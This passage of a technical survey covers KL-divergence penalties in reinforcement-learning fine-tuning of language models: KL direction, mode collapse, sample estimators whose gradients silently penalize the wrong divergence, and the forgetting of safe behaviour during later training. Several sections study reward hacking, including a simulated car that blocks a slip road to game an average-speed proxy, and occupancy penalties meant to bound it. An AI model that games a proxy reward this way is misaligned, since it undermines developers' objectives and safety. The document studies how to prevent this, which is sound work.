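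That explanation is doubtful, because successive policies are usually close together, and the two directions of KL nearly agree for small changes. The formula for the forward penalty suggests another cause. For each token, it subtracts a multiple of u log u from the reward, where u is the token's old probability divided by its new one. If a token has fallen from 20% to 10%, then u = 2 and u log u is 1.39. Subtracting this teaches the model to use the token even less, although forward KL would shrink if the token became more common again. If a token has risen from 20% to 40%, u log u is −0.35, so subtracting it increases the reward and teaches the model to use the token even more.

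PPO treats the reward as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the formula pushes the probabilities of both tokens in the wrong direction. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives the correct term for the current token, 1 − u, which is −1 for the first token and 0.5 for the second. If the code follows the printed formula, the lower reward is weak evidence about forward KL.

**Distance from a fixed reference.** *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* comes closest to the choice developers face in preference fine-tuning. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@16 on six benchmarks. The last two columns come from runs that subtracted a baseline from the penalty to make it less one-sided.

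| Benchmark | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL with baseline | Forward KL with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 75.2% |
| AIME24 | 32.2% | 22.3% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| AIME25 | 11.8% | 18.9% | 19.9% | 10.5% |
| AMC23 | 79.2% | 70.6% | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| MinervaMath | 48.0% | 46.4% | 47.8% | 46.9% |

Reverse KL did better than forward KL on five of the six benchmarks without the baseline and on four with it. With the baseline, forward KL was well ahead on MATH500. Adding the baseline lowered reverse KL's MATH500 score by 16.6 points, more than the 9.2-point gap between the two directions. A baseline should ideally reduce noise without changing the objective, but this one depends on the length of the reply, which the model controls, so it may also change the objective.

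According to the paper, reverse KL gave better results because forward KL keeps the output more random than is useful for mathematics. A difference in penalty strength could have the same effect, and the paper lists only one value of β, 0.01. The reported standard deviations come from resampling the answers, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the seven-point gap there is about two problems.

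It is also unclear which forward penalty the runs used. The appendix defines the forward estimates for samples from the reference policy, but the training algorithm samples from the model. Averaged over the model's samples, the appendix version of the estimate in the table equals chi-squared minus reverse KL, while a different formula in the main text equals forward KL. The table compares forward and reverse KL only if the code used the main-text formula.

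Huang, Xu and colleagues wanted to stop GRPO from eliminating rare but useful tokens such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They penalize the policy's distance from a filtered copy of itself, made by removing every next token that is at most 2% as likely as the top one and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The penalty applies only where the sampled token is among the least likely 1% in the batch, survived the filter, and belongs to a reply that scored below its group's average.

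With forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), the method averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 57.4% under the same on-policy training. Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), gave clearly worse results. Huang and colleagues argue that reverse KL forces the model to imitate a target that is only a rough guide, whereas forward KL mainly stops the model from dropping plausible tokens.

A more basic problem is that KL(model ‖ target) is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a filtered token, because the target gives those tokens none. The code must cap or omit the infinite terms, and the result may depend on how it does so. Forward KL, or KL(target ‖ model), stays small, at about 0.02 if the filter removes 2% of the probability. This is a good reason to use forward KL with this target, but it doesn't apply to a fixed reference that gives every token some probability.

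The DAR paper tested KL direction only on helpfulness, but its comparison of whole algorithms also included a harmlessness task. GPT-4-Turbo judged each trained model's replies against those of the starting model. On helpfulness, DAR won 93.2% of these comparisons and GRPO won 86.9%. On harmlessness, DAR won 85.8% and GRPO won 85.5%. An advantage in helpfulness therefore needn't carry over to safety, even with the same algorithms and base model.

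The harmlessness score is also a weak substitute for the rate of harmful replies, because a reply can win by being slightly more cautious when both are safe, or lose when both are dangerous. In the paper's comparison of possible judges with human labels, an earlier version of GPT-4 agreed with people only 56% of the time when it chose the less harmful of two replies, and 79% of the time when it scored each reply separately. There are no harmlessness results for Llama-3 judges, because their own safety training often led to invalid judgements.

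### The dispute over diversity

Reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate but less varied. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe models whose single-attempt accuracy rises while pass@k falls. They connect this to standard training objectives, including those with a reverse-KL penalty, and recommend other f-divergences. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that reverse KL is mode-seeking and so reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds.

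As Dymetman's example showed, this account is correct for a model with limited capacity. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, considers a target made of separate components and a model that can represent only one of them. If the model matches a component with weight w, KL(model ‖ target) is −log w. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergences are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61, so minimizing the divergence leads the model to match the largest component, and leaving out the others adds no further penalty.

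Supervised training minimizes KL(data ‖ model), which penalizes the model for leaving out replies found in the data. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this divergence grows without limit as the probability the model gives to any set of those replies approaches zero.

Both results are about fitting a fixed target, and neither shows that a flexible model loses diversity under a reverse-KL penalty. With a right-or-wrong reward, the ideal policy's success rate, s, is never below the reference's. Its pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k, so pass@k can't fall below its starting value on any prompt, whichever f-divergence developers use. If pass@k does fall, the cause must be the training process, limited capacity, or poor generalization to new prompts. As shown earlier, plain gradient ascent on logits eventually gives one of several tied replies all the probability,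 even without a KL penalty.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compares GRPO with and without a reverse KL penalty in the loss on three sizes of Qwen3. The results don't fit the idea that reverse KL is the main cause of lost diversity, because removing the penalty did not consistently raise pass@16. At 1.7 billion parameters, each version had the higher pass@16 on three of the six benchmarks. At 4 billion, the version with the penalty was higher on all six, and at 30 billion the version without it was higher on all six. Every trained model also had a higher pass@16 than its base model on every benchmark, although a fall might still appear with more than 16 attempts.

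#### The target itself may be narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the objective. They call a policy multimodal if every high-reward reply has a high probability, and they ask whether the best policy under common settings has this property. Under reverse KL, the ratio between two replies' probabilities satisfies

log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

A small β magnifies small differences in reward. If two replies are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, at β = 0.001 the one with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely. Equally rewarded replies keep the relative likelihood they had under the reference at any β, so a correct reply that started out rare remains rare.

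Forward KL can also concentrate the policy on one reply when β is small. Suppose two replies each have a reference probability of 50% and earn rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.001, forward KL gives the second reply a probability of 0.5%, which is far more than reverse KL gives it but still leaves 99.5% on the first. At β = 0.1, the second reply gets 29% under forward KL and 27% under reverse KL. In this example, β affects diversity much more than the direction of the KL does, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue.

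When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β decides which reply is more common. In one of their simulations, the likelier of two good replies earned 0.75 and the rarer one earned 1, and their log-probabilities under the reference were −4.05 and −5.95. The two should become equally likely at

β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

The simulated policy preferred the common reply at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10, as the formula predicts.

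Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse", because a model can be collapsed under one definition and not under another. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, but the proof establishes only that every reply keeps a nonzero probability. A reply with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition, though in practice it will never be sampled. Under GX-Chen and colleagues' definition, a policy can be collapsed even if it keeps all of the reference's variety among correct replies, because the reference itself may strongly favour one of them. Researchers who study falling pass@k test whether training has made the model worse.

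#### Expected return as the cause

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. Under idealized training, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to the difference in their rewards, so an outcome with even a slightly higher reward eventually becomes far more likely than the other.

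This agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues in the ideal case, because Müller and Cayci's theorem shows that longer natural-gradient training is equivalent to a weaker reverse-KL penalty. Neither account predicts that exactly tied replies will drift apart under ideal training, so when they do, the optimizer or sampling noise is the more likely cause.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. Taken literally, the new objective can't train anything, because the average of r/p over the model's own outputs is Σ r, which doesn't depend on the policy as long as every outcome stays possible. It works if the algorithm holds 1/p fixed when computing the gradient, which then becomes

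Σ r(y) ∇log p(y)

This is also the gradient for minimizing forward KL from a distribution proportional to reward, so correct replies with equal rewards end up equally likely. But many low-reward outcomes can together get more probability than a good one. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have rewards of 0.01 each, the best gets only 9% of the probability. A KL penalty added to this method no longer has to prevent collapse, and β sets the balance between the reward-proportional policy and the reference.

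GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a common high-reward reply z as an anchor and replaces the reward of every reply above a quality threshold with

r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

Under reverse KL, the added term cancels the reference policy's preference among those replies, so the best policy gives them all the same probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity and better performance with either KL direction, both in language models and in models that design molecules.

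Removing that preference makes errors in the quality check more dangerous. Suppose the check passes a good reply with a reference probability of 50% and mistakenly passes a harmful one with a reference probability of 0.1%. If both earn the same reward, an ordinary KL penalty in either direction keeps the good reply 500 times as likely as the harmful one. MARA makes them equally likely, as does inverse probability scaling without a KL penalty. Both methods therefore need a more reliable check than ordinary training does, and developers who use them should measure the rate of harmful replies as well as diversity.

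## Checking that the code penalizes the intended distance

Developers can choose a reverse-KL penalty and still run code that reduces forward KL or applies no penalty. The error is usually in how the code estimates KL from samples. An exact calculation would sum over every possible reply, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens. Training code therefore samples replies from the model and averages some function of their probabilities.

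### Three estimators

For a reply y sampled from the trained policy, let w = π_ref(y)/π(y). The common estimators of reverse KL are:

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = ½(log w)²
- k3 = w − 1 − log w

k1 is the definition of reverse KL applied to one sample. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the other two to a blog post by John Schulman. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. The average of w over the model's own samples is 1, so the extra term leaves the mean unchanged while cancelling much of the noise. k2 comes from a Taylor approximation and is accurate only when the two policies are close.

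Suppose a model's first token either starts a refusal or doesn't. The reference policy refuses 10% of the time and the trained policy 60%, so w, the reference probability divided by the trained probability, is 1/6 for a refusal and 2.25 otherwise. The exact reverse KL is 0.751.

| Estimator | Value for a refusal | Value otherwise | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.792 | −0.811 | 0.751 | 1.626 |
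| k2 | 1.605 | 0.329 | 1.095 | 0.391 |
| k3 | 0.958 | 0.439 | 0.751 | 0.065 |

k3 has the right mean and by far the lowest variance. Its advantage is greater near the reference. If the trained policy refuses 11% of the time, k1 needs about 600 times as many samples as k3 for the same precision. But k3 can also be the noisier of the two. If the reference refuses 60% of the time and the trained policy 10%, the variance is 0.78 for k3 and 0.61 for k1, because w is 6 whenever the model refuses.

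### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the KL, and an estimator with the right mean can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the value of the estimator k for each reply and how often each reply comes up:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

Code that puts k in the loss differentiates k itself and gives only the first term, while code that subtracts k from the reward treats k as a constant and gives only the second.

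Take k3 in the loss, the form that GRPO made popular. Since ∇w = −w∇log π,

E[∇k3] = −E[w ∇log π] + E[∇log π]

The last term is zero, as in the earlier derivation of the Fisher matrix. Writing out the other average gives

E[∇k3] = −Σ π(y) [π_ref(y)/π(y)] ∇log π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The code reports reverse KL accurately, but its updates reduce forward KL, which Tang and Munos call "reverse". The best policy is therefore the one that is best under a forward-KL penalty. In the earlier example of a rare bad reply, with β = 1, a mistaken reward of 2.0 is then enough to raise that reply's probability to 50%, compared with 6.9 under a reverse-KL penalty.

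The next table gives the average gradient with respect to the refusal logit for the refusal example. The exact gradient is 0.625 for reverse KL and 0.500 for forward KL.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.625 (reverse KL) | 0 (no penalty) |
| k2 | 0.306 (neither) | 0.625 (reverse KL) |
| k3 | 0.125 (reverse minus forward) | 0.500 (forward KL) |

k2 has the wrong mean but gives the right gradient in the loss. For k1 and k3, using the estimator in both places also gives the right gradient, because the two terms then add up to the whole.

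Tang and Munos show that the penalty from k3 in the loss is a side effect of the term w − 1, which is there to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant λ leaves the estimate of reverse KL unbiased, but makes the gradient λ times that of forward KL. Changing λ to adjust the noise would therefore also change the strength of the penalty.

k3 in the reward is more dangerous, because it subtracts the gradient of forward KL and so pays the model for dropping replies that the reference gives. Suppose refusals have fallen from 60% under the reference to 10%. k3 is then 3.21 for a refusal and 0.26 otherwise, so the penalty falls mainly on refusals and makes them rarer still. This objective has no best policy, since forward KL grows without limit as any reply disappears.

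These results assume that the samples come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that if they come from an older policy, using k2 in the loss also gives a biased gradient, though generally a less biased one than k1 or k3 gives.

### What happens in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

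k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance are to blame, and the reward for dropping replies gives a more specific explanation. k1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty, but it adds noise. Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1 and stable at 0.05, while the paper contradicts itself about 0.1.

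The other two configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, trained stably. Shah and colleagues compared them on two mathematics benchmarks and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging over three seeds. k1 in the reward did better on every task. The average relative gains over k3 in the loss were:

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6.2% | 19.1% |
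| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that configurations with unbiased gradients should be the default. Their comparison supports k1 in the reward for these tasks, but the two methods differ in several ways. k1 in the reward penalizes the reverse KL of whole replies, whereas k3 in the loss penalizes forward KL token by token. The same β can also produce a stronger penalty in one than in the other. Lower values of β gave better results under both methods, and k3 in the loss kept the model closer to the reference in forward KL, so it may have done worse partly because its penalty was stronger. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without any penalty did best.

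At β = 0.1, using either k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat using k3 in the loss alone. These versions share the intended gradient but differ in noise, so their advantage probably comes from the objective they share.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from replies that older versions of itself produced. With Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle, training was unstable without a penalty, and also with either k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. Using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept it stable, even though none of these four configurations has an unbiased gradient in this setting.

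The choice of estimator matters less when the model stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and found that using k3 in the loss and using a correct reverse-KL gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They then trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model, which is much farther from the 8B model's starting point. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

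### Tokens or whole replies

The reverse KL between two distributions over whole replies is the sum of the KLs between their next-token distributions, averaged over text that the trained model writes. Differentiating each token's KL separately still leaves something out, because an early token affects which later tokens the model has to choose. If ℓ_s is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for token s, the two gradients are

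whole reply: E[ Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + …) ∇log π(y_t) ]

token by token: E[ Σ_t ℓ_t ∇log π(y_t) ]

Suppose a reply starts with A or B, each with probability 50% under both policies. After A, the trained model refuses 60% of the time and the reference 10%. After B, they behave identically. The token-level gradient for the first choice is zero because the two policies agree there. The whole-reply gradient is 0.25 × 0.751 ≈ 0.19, so the model moves back towards the reference partly by starting with A less often. The Kakade divergence lowered the rate of asking in the earlier example of clarifying questions for the same reason.

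Researchers disagree about whether the whole-reply or token-level KL penalty is better. In Tang and Munos's imitation test, whole-reply gradients reduced KL faster than token-level ones. *EMA Policy Gradient* recommends the token-level penalty for long reasoning and agent tasks with reliable rewards, because the whole-reply version penalizes each token for every later departure from the reference. Its estimator computes the KL exactly for the k most likely next tokens and samples one of the rest, so both the KL estimate and its token-level gradient are unbiased. Shah and colleagues' results favour the whole-reply version, but replies in their main tests had at most 1,024 tokens, so the two recommendations may apply to different reply lengths.

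### Actions or the states they lead to

An agent's actions also change its environment, and small changes in those actions can add up. Suppose that under the reference policy, an agent has a 0.1% chance per step of entering a harmful state that it can't leave, and that training raises this chance to 1%. The reverse KL between the action probabilities is only 0.014 per step, but over 100 steps the chance of reaching the harmful state rises from 9.5% to 63%.

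In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the reference policy. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They assume that the proxy, the reward used in training, has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

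Let G′ be the rise in proxy reward over the reference policy and G the rise in true reward, each in standard deviations measured under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ [G′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, much like Huang and colleagues' argument for χPO. If r = 0.8 and G′ = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 when χ² = 1. When χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so it no longer rules out reward hacking. In some problems no policy makes the bound positive, even though a better policy exists.

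They also prove that a penalty on any f-divergence between action probabilities, averaged over steps, can't give such a guarantee. For every such penalty, there is some task in which a policy improves the penalized proxy but has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The proof fixes the penalty before picking a task long enough for it to fail. By the data-processing inequality, summing the action KL over the run with the same discounting does bound the KL between occupancy measures. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a penalty rescaled for each task's length could work.

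Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) trains a classifier to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from those of a reference policy. The classifier's output estimates the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures, and ORPO subtracts the resulting penalty from the reward. In a traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, a controlled car blocked a slip road, which let motorway traffic go faster.

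The table gives the median true reward over five seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
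| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Occupancy penalties did better than action penalties in all four tasks. In the pandemic task, action penalties only matched the reference policy, within the noise, and in insulin dosing both action penalties scored slightly below it. Each score uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which developers normally can't measure. The definition of a state also matters. When the penalty covered states without actions, chi-squared scored only −2.18 in traffic.

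For a language model writing a single reply, action and occupancy penalties coincide, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools. For KL, whether they differ depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, the tools' probabilities cancel from the ratio and the penalties still coincide. If the state is the condition of a database, many transcripts can lead to the same state, so the penalties can differ.

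Laidlaw and colleagues also compared chi-squared with KL in preference fine-tuning of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Median scores from a larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, were 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, and one of the five KL runs collapsed into reward hacking. But their code used k3 as the KL penalty in the loss and π/π_ref + π_ref/π − 2 as the chi-squared penalty. With samples from the current policy, the k3 penalty reduces forward KL and the chi-squared penalty reduces forward KL plus half of chi-squared, so the experiment doesn't test the usual reverse-KL penalty.

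Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation:

G ≥ rG′ − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G′²)

With r = 0.8 and G′ = χ² = 1, this guarantees a rise of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Policies trained on this bound had higher worst-case rewards than ORPO's in every environment tested. The method optimizes worst-case reward, but Liu and colleagues also report higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations.

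### Tests to run before training

The most direct test uses a vocabulary small enough for exact sums. For example, a vocabulary of three tokens gives nine possible two-token replies. The developer computes the gradient that the training code gives for each reply, weights it by the reply's probability and adds up the results. The total should match the exact gradient of the intended divergence. Shah and colleagues ran a sampled version of this test on binary sequences, and only k1 in the reward had low bias.

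The test policy should be far from the reference. When the two policies are equal, every average gradient in the earlier table is zero, and at refusal rates of 11% and 10% the reverse and forward gradients differ by only 4%. Test replies need at least two tokens, or the test can't distinguish a token-level penalty from a penalty on the whole reply. If training will reuse old samples, the test should too.

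A second test trains a small policy to convergence and compares it with the known optimum. In the firework example with β = 0.25, the trained policy should give detailed figures 1.8% of the time under reverse KL. A result of 11% means the code penalizes forward KL instead, and a result near zero suggests the penalty is missing. Setting the reward to zero and checking that the policy returns to the reference is less informative, because it also returns there under forward KL.

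| Fault | Result of the exact test | Likely symptom in a full run |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | Average gradient is zero | Changing β changes only the noise |
| k3 in the loss | Gradient matches forward KL | Training is stable, but rare replies with mistaken high rewards spread too easily |
| k3 in the reward | Gradient is reverse minus forward KL | Replies that have become rare vanish, and training may collapse |
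| Token-level penalty where whole-reply was intended | Early tokens get no penalty for later differences | The model keeps choosing openings after which it departs from the reference |
| Action penalty in a long task | Action gradient is correct | KL per step stays low while the agent reaches unfamiliar states |

The exact test can't reveal the last fault, because the code does what its author intended. For agents, developers can train a classifier, like ORPO's, to distinguish states visited by the trained policy from those visited by the reference policy. If the classifier becomes more accurate while the action KL stays flat, the penalty is missing a change in which states the agent visits.

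## Protecting safe behaviour while training on another task

Developers often keep training a model after its safety training, for example to improve its mathematics, and some companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data. The new objective usually contains no safety requirement, so safe behaviour survives only if the training happens not to change it. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during later training catastrophic forgetting. If some distance from the original model predicts this loss, developers can monitor that distance or penalize it.

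### Which distance predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, on picking up a can. The reward for reinforcement learning was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They varied the training settings for both methods and compared models that did equally well on the new task. They measured the language models' forgetting on six general benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, common sense and programming. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

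Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more runs to find the cause of forgetting than was practical with large models, so they built a small image task. They first trained a three-layer network to label pictures of digits and clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone, counting any label of the right parity as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Using the results of many runs, they fitted a quadratic curve relating forgetting to each candidate distance. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

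| Distance from the original model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Euclidean, output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Euclidean, internal activations | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The output distances in the table were measured only on digit images, yet forward KL predicted the damage to performance on clothing images almost perfectly. In the language-model experiments, forward KL on the new task's prompts predicted the damage with an R² of 0.71.

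The weight measures were much worse at predicting forgetting. Some runs changed the weights a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. The Fisher-weighted measure's poor result is surprising, because the measure was computed on inputs from the earlier task, where it should approximate KL for small changes. The changes may have been too large for that approximation, or the Fisher estimate may have been too crude. These runs had no weight penalty, and adding one would alter which weights training moves, so a measure that predicts forgetting poorly can still be useful as a penalty.

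Shenfeld and colleagues also attribute an earlier finding, that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights, to 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds many small updates to zero. With 32-bit arithmetic, the updates were no longer sparse and the models performed just as well.

### The answers in the training data

Suppose the network already gives each of the five even labels 20% of the time for a picture of a 4. Reinforcement learning has nothing to correct, because every even label counts as right. But one of the supervised datasets labelled every even digit 0, and learning those labels moves the policy by a reverse KL of log 5 ≈ 1.61 without any gain in accuracy. Another dataset labelled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and learning those labels moves the policy by 0.92.

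*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates the necessary part of such a change from the rest. If the original model succeeds on a prompt with probability z and the trained model with probability α, the forward KL equals

z log(z/α) + (1 − z) log[(1 − z)/(1 − α)] + z·K₁ + (1 − z)·K₀

K₁ is the forward KL between the two models' distributions over correct replies, and K₀ is the same for wrong replies. The first two terms depend only on the success rates. The other two are zero when training multiplies the probabilities of all correct replies by one factor and those of all wrong replies by another, as projection does.

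The formula also shows that forward KL is an imperfect measure of damage. With z = 0.5 and no avoidable change, raising α from 99% to 99.99% increases the forward KL from 1.6 to 3.9, although the model behaves almost the same. Comparing models at equal success rates avoids this problem.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by constructing ideal labels. For each image, they removed the labels of the wrong parity from the original model's distribution, rescaled the rest and sampled training labels from the result. They define this distribution as the fully accurate one with the smallest forward KL. As with the complete ban earlier, that KL is infinite for every candidate, but the rescaled distribution is the limit. Supervised training on these labels retained more accuracy on clothing than reinforcement learning did, and supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement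 learning matched reinforcement learning. In this task, then, retention depended more on which answers the model was trained on than on the training algorithm.

A language model can forget other tasks even when it is trained on its own correct answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. In one supervised version, they sampled five replies to each prompt from the initial model and kept the correct ones. These replies come from the same kind of filtered distribution as the ideal labels. After this supervised training on general knowledge, Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost an average of 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 0.5 under GRPO. Its forward KL was 3.0, against 0.4 for GRPO, so supervised training had not stayed close to its target. This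 is probably because repeated training on a few samples teaches the model their exact wording. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the researchers generated fresh samples at the start of each epoch.

### The theorem behind RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theorem that, with a right-or-wrong reward, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. In their experiments, however, forward KL was the better predictor. The direction of the KL hardly affects which policy an unrestricted model reaches, because projecting onto a complete ban gives the same policy either way. It can matter if the model cannot represent that policy.

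The proof treats training as two alternating projections. One removes the wrong replies from the current policy and rescales the others. The other fits the model to the result by minimizing KL(filtered ‖ model). The theorem assumes that:

- the problem has one step and finitely many replies;
- the policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term;
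- every policy in the family gives every reply some probability;
- the family contains a fully correct policy;
- the second projection is exact, or its errors over all steps have a finite sum.

The third and fourth assumptions contradict each other if any reply is wrong, since a policy that gives wrong replies some probability isn't fully correct. Allowing limits of policies in the family removes the contradiction.

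The earlier example has three replies with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first is wrong. It can be used to test the theorem because a softmax table with one logit per reply is an exponential family. Exact projections reach (0, 0.75, 0.25) in one round, but plain gradient ascent on the logits ends at (0, 1, 0).

The last assumption, that the projection errors have a finite sum, fails because a policy-gradient update takes one step towards the filtered distribution and then computes a new target, instead of completing the projection. If p₁ is the probability of the wrong reply after an update, the projection error is at least −log(1 − p₁), which is at least p₁. With step size η, the next update changes each logit by at most ηp₁. If the errors had a finite sum, the logits would therefore stay bounded, so p₁ could not approach zero and training could not reach a fully correct policy.

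Projection errors can change the endpoint even when their sum is finite. Suppose the first projection lands on (0, 0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0.75, 0.25), an error of 0.13. If every later projection is exact, the policy stays at (0, 0.5, 0.5). The theorem's extension to inexact projections is therefore unsound, although the theorem is sound for exact ones.

Natural gradient reaches the nearest policy in this example, as Müller and Cayci's theorem implies. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally aren't exponential families. The claim that reinforcement learning keeps large models close to their starting policy therefore rests on the experiments.

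### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty lowered average final accuracy only from 60.0% to 59.5%, although training became unstable and needed restarts.

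Shenfeld and colleagues summarize this explanation as learning from negative examples, meaning that reinforcement learning makes wrong replies less likely. The June 2026 version of the paper instead gives selective updates as the explanation. Under GRPO, a prompt causes no reward-driven update when its sampled replies are all right or all wrong, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing the model towards the example answer in both cases.

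Shenfeld and colleagues tested negative examples directly on the chemistry task, using four methods:

| | Penalizes wrong replies | Uses only correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | GRPO | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
| Fixed data | SimPO | Supervised fine-tuning |

The two on-policy methods caused less forgetting and a smaller shift in KL, whether or not they penalized wrong replies. This also counts against part of the selective-update explanation, because this version of REINFORCE still updates the model when every sampled reply is correct.

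Chen and colleagues found a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B. After training on general knowledge, the model lost 38.5 points on other tasks under supervised fine-tuning and nothing under GRPO or REINFORCE. But it learned less with REINFORCE, gaining 8.6 points on the new task compared with 14.6 with GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. These comparisons suggest that on-policy data is the main reason the model kept its performance on other tasks.

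Neither version of REINFORCE updates the model when every reply is wrong, so this part of Lai and colleagues' explanation remains possible. But when they removed prompts that the model couldn't answer at the start of each task, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If such prompts mainly added harmful noise, removing them should have reduced forgetting. Their supervised runs also used ten times the learning rate of their reinforcement-learning runs, which may account for some of the original gap. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by testing a range of learning rates.

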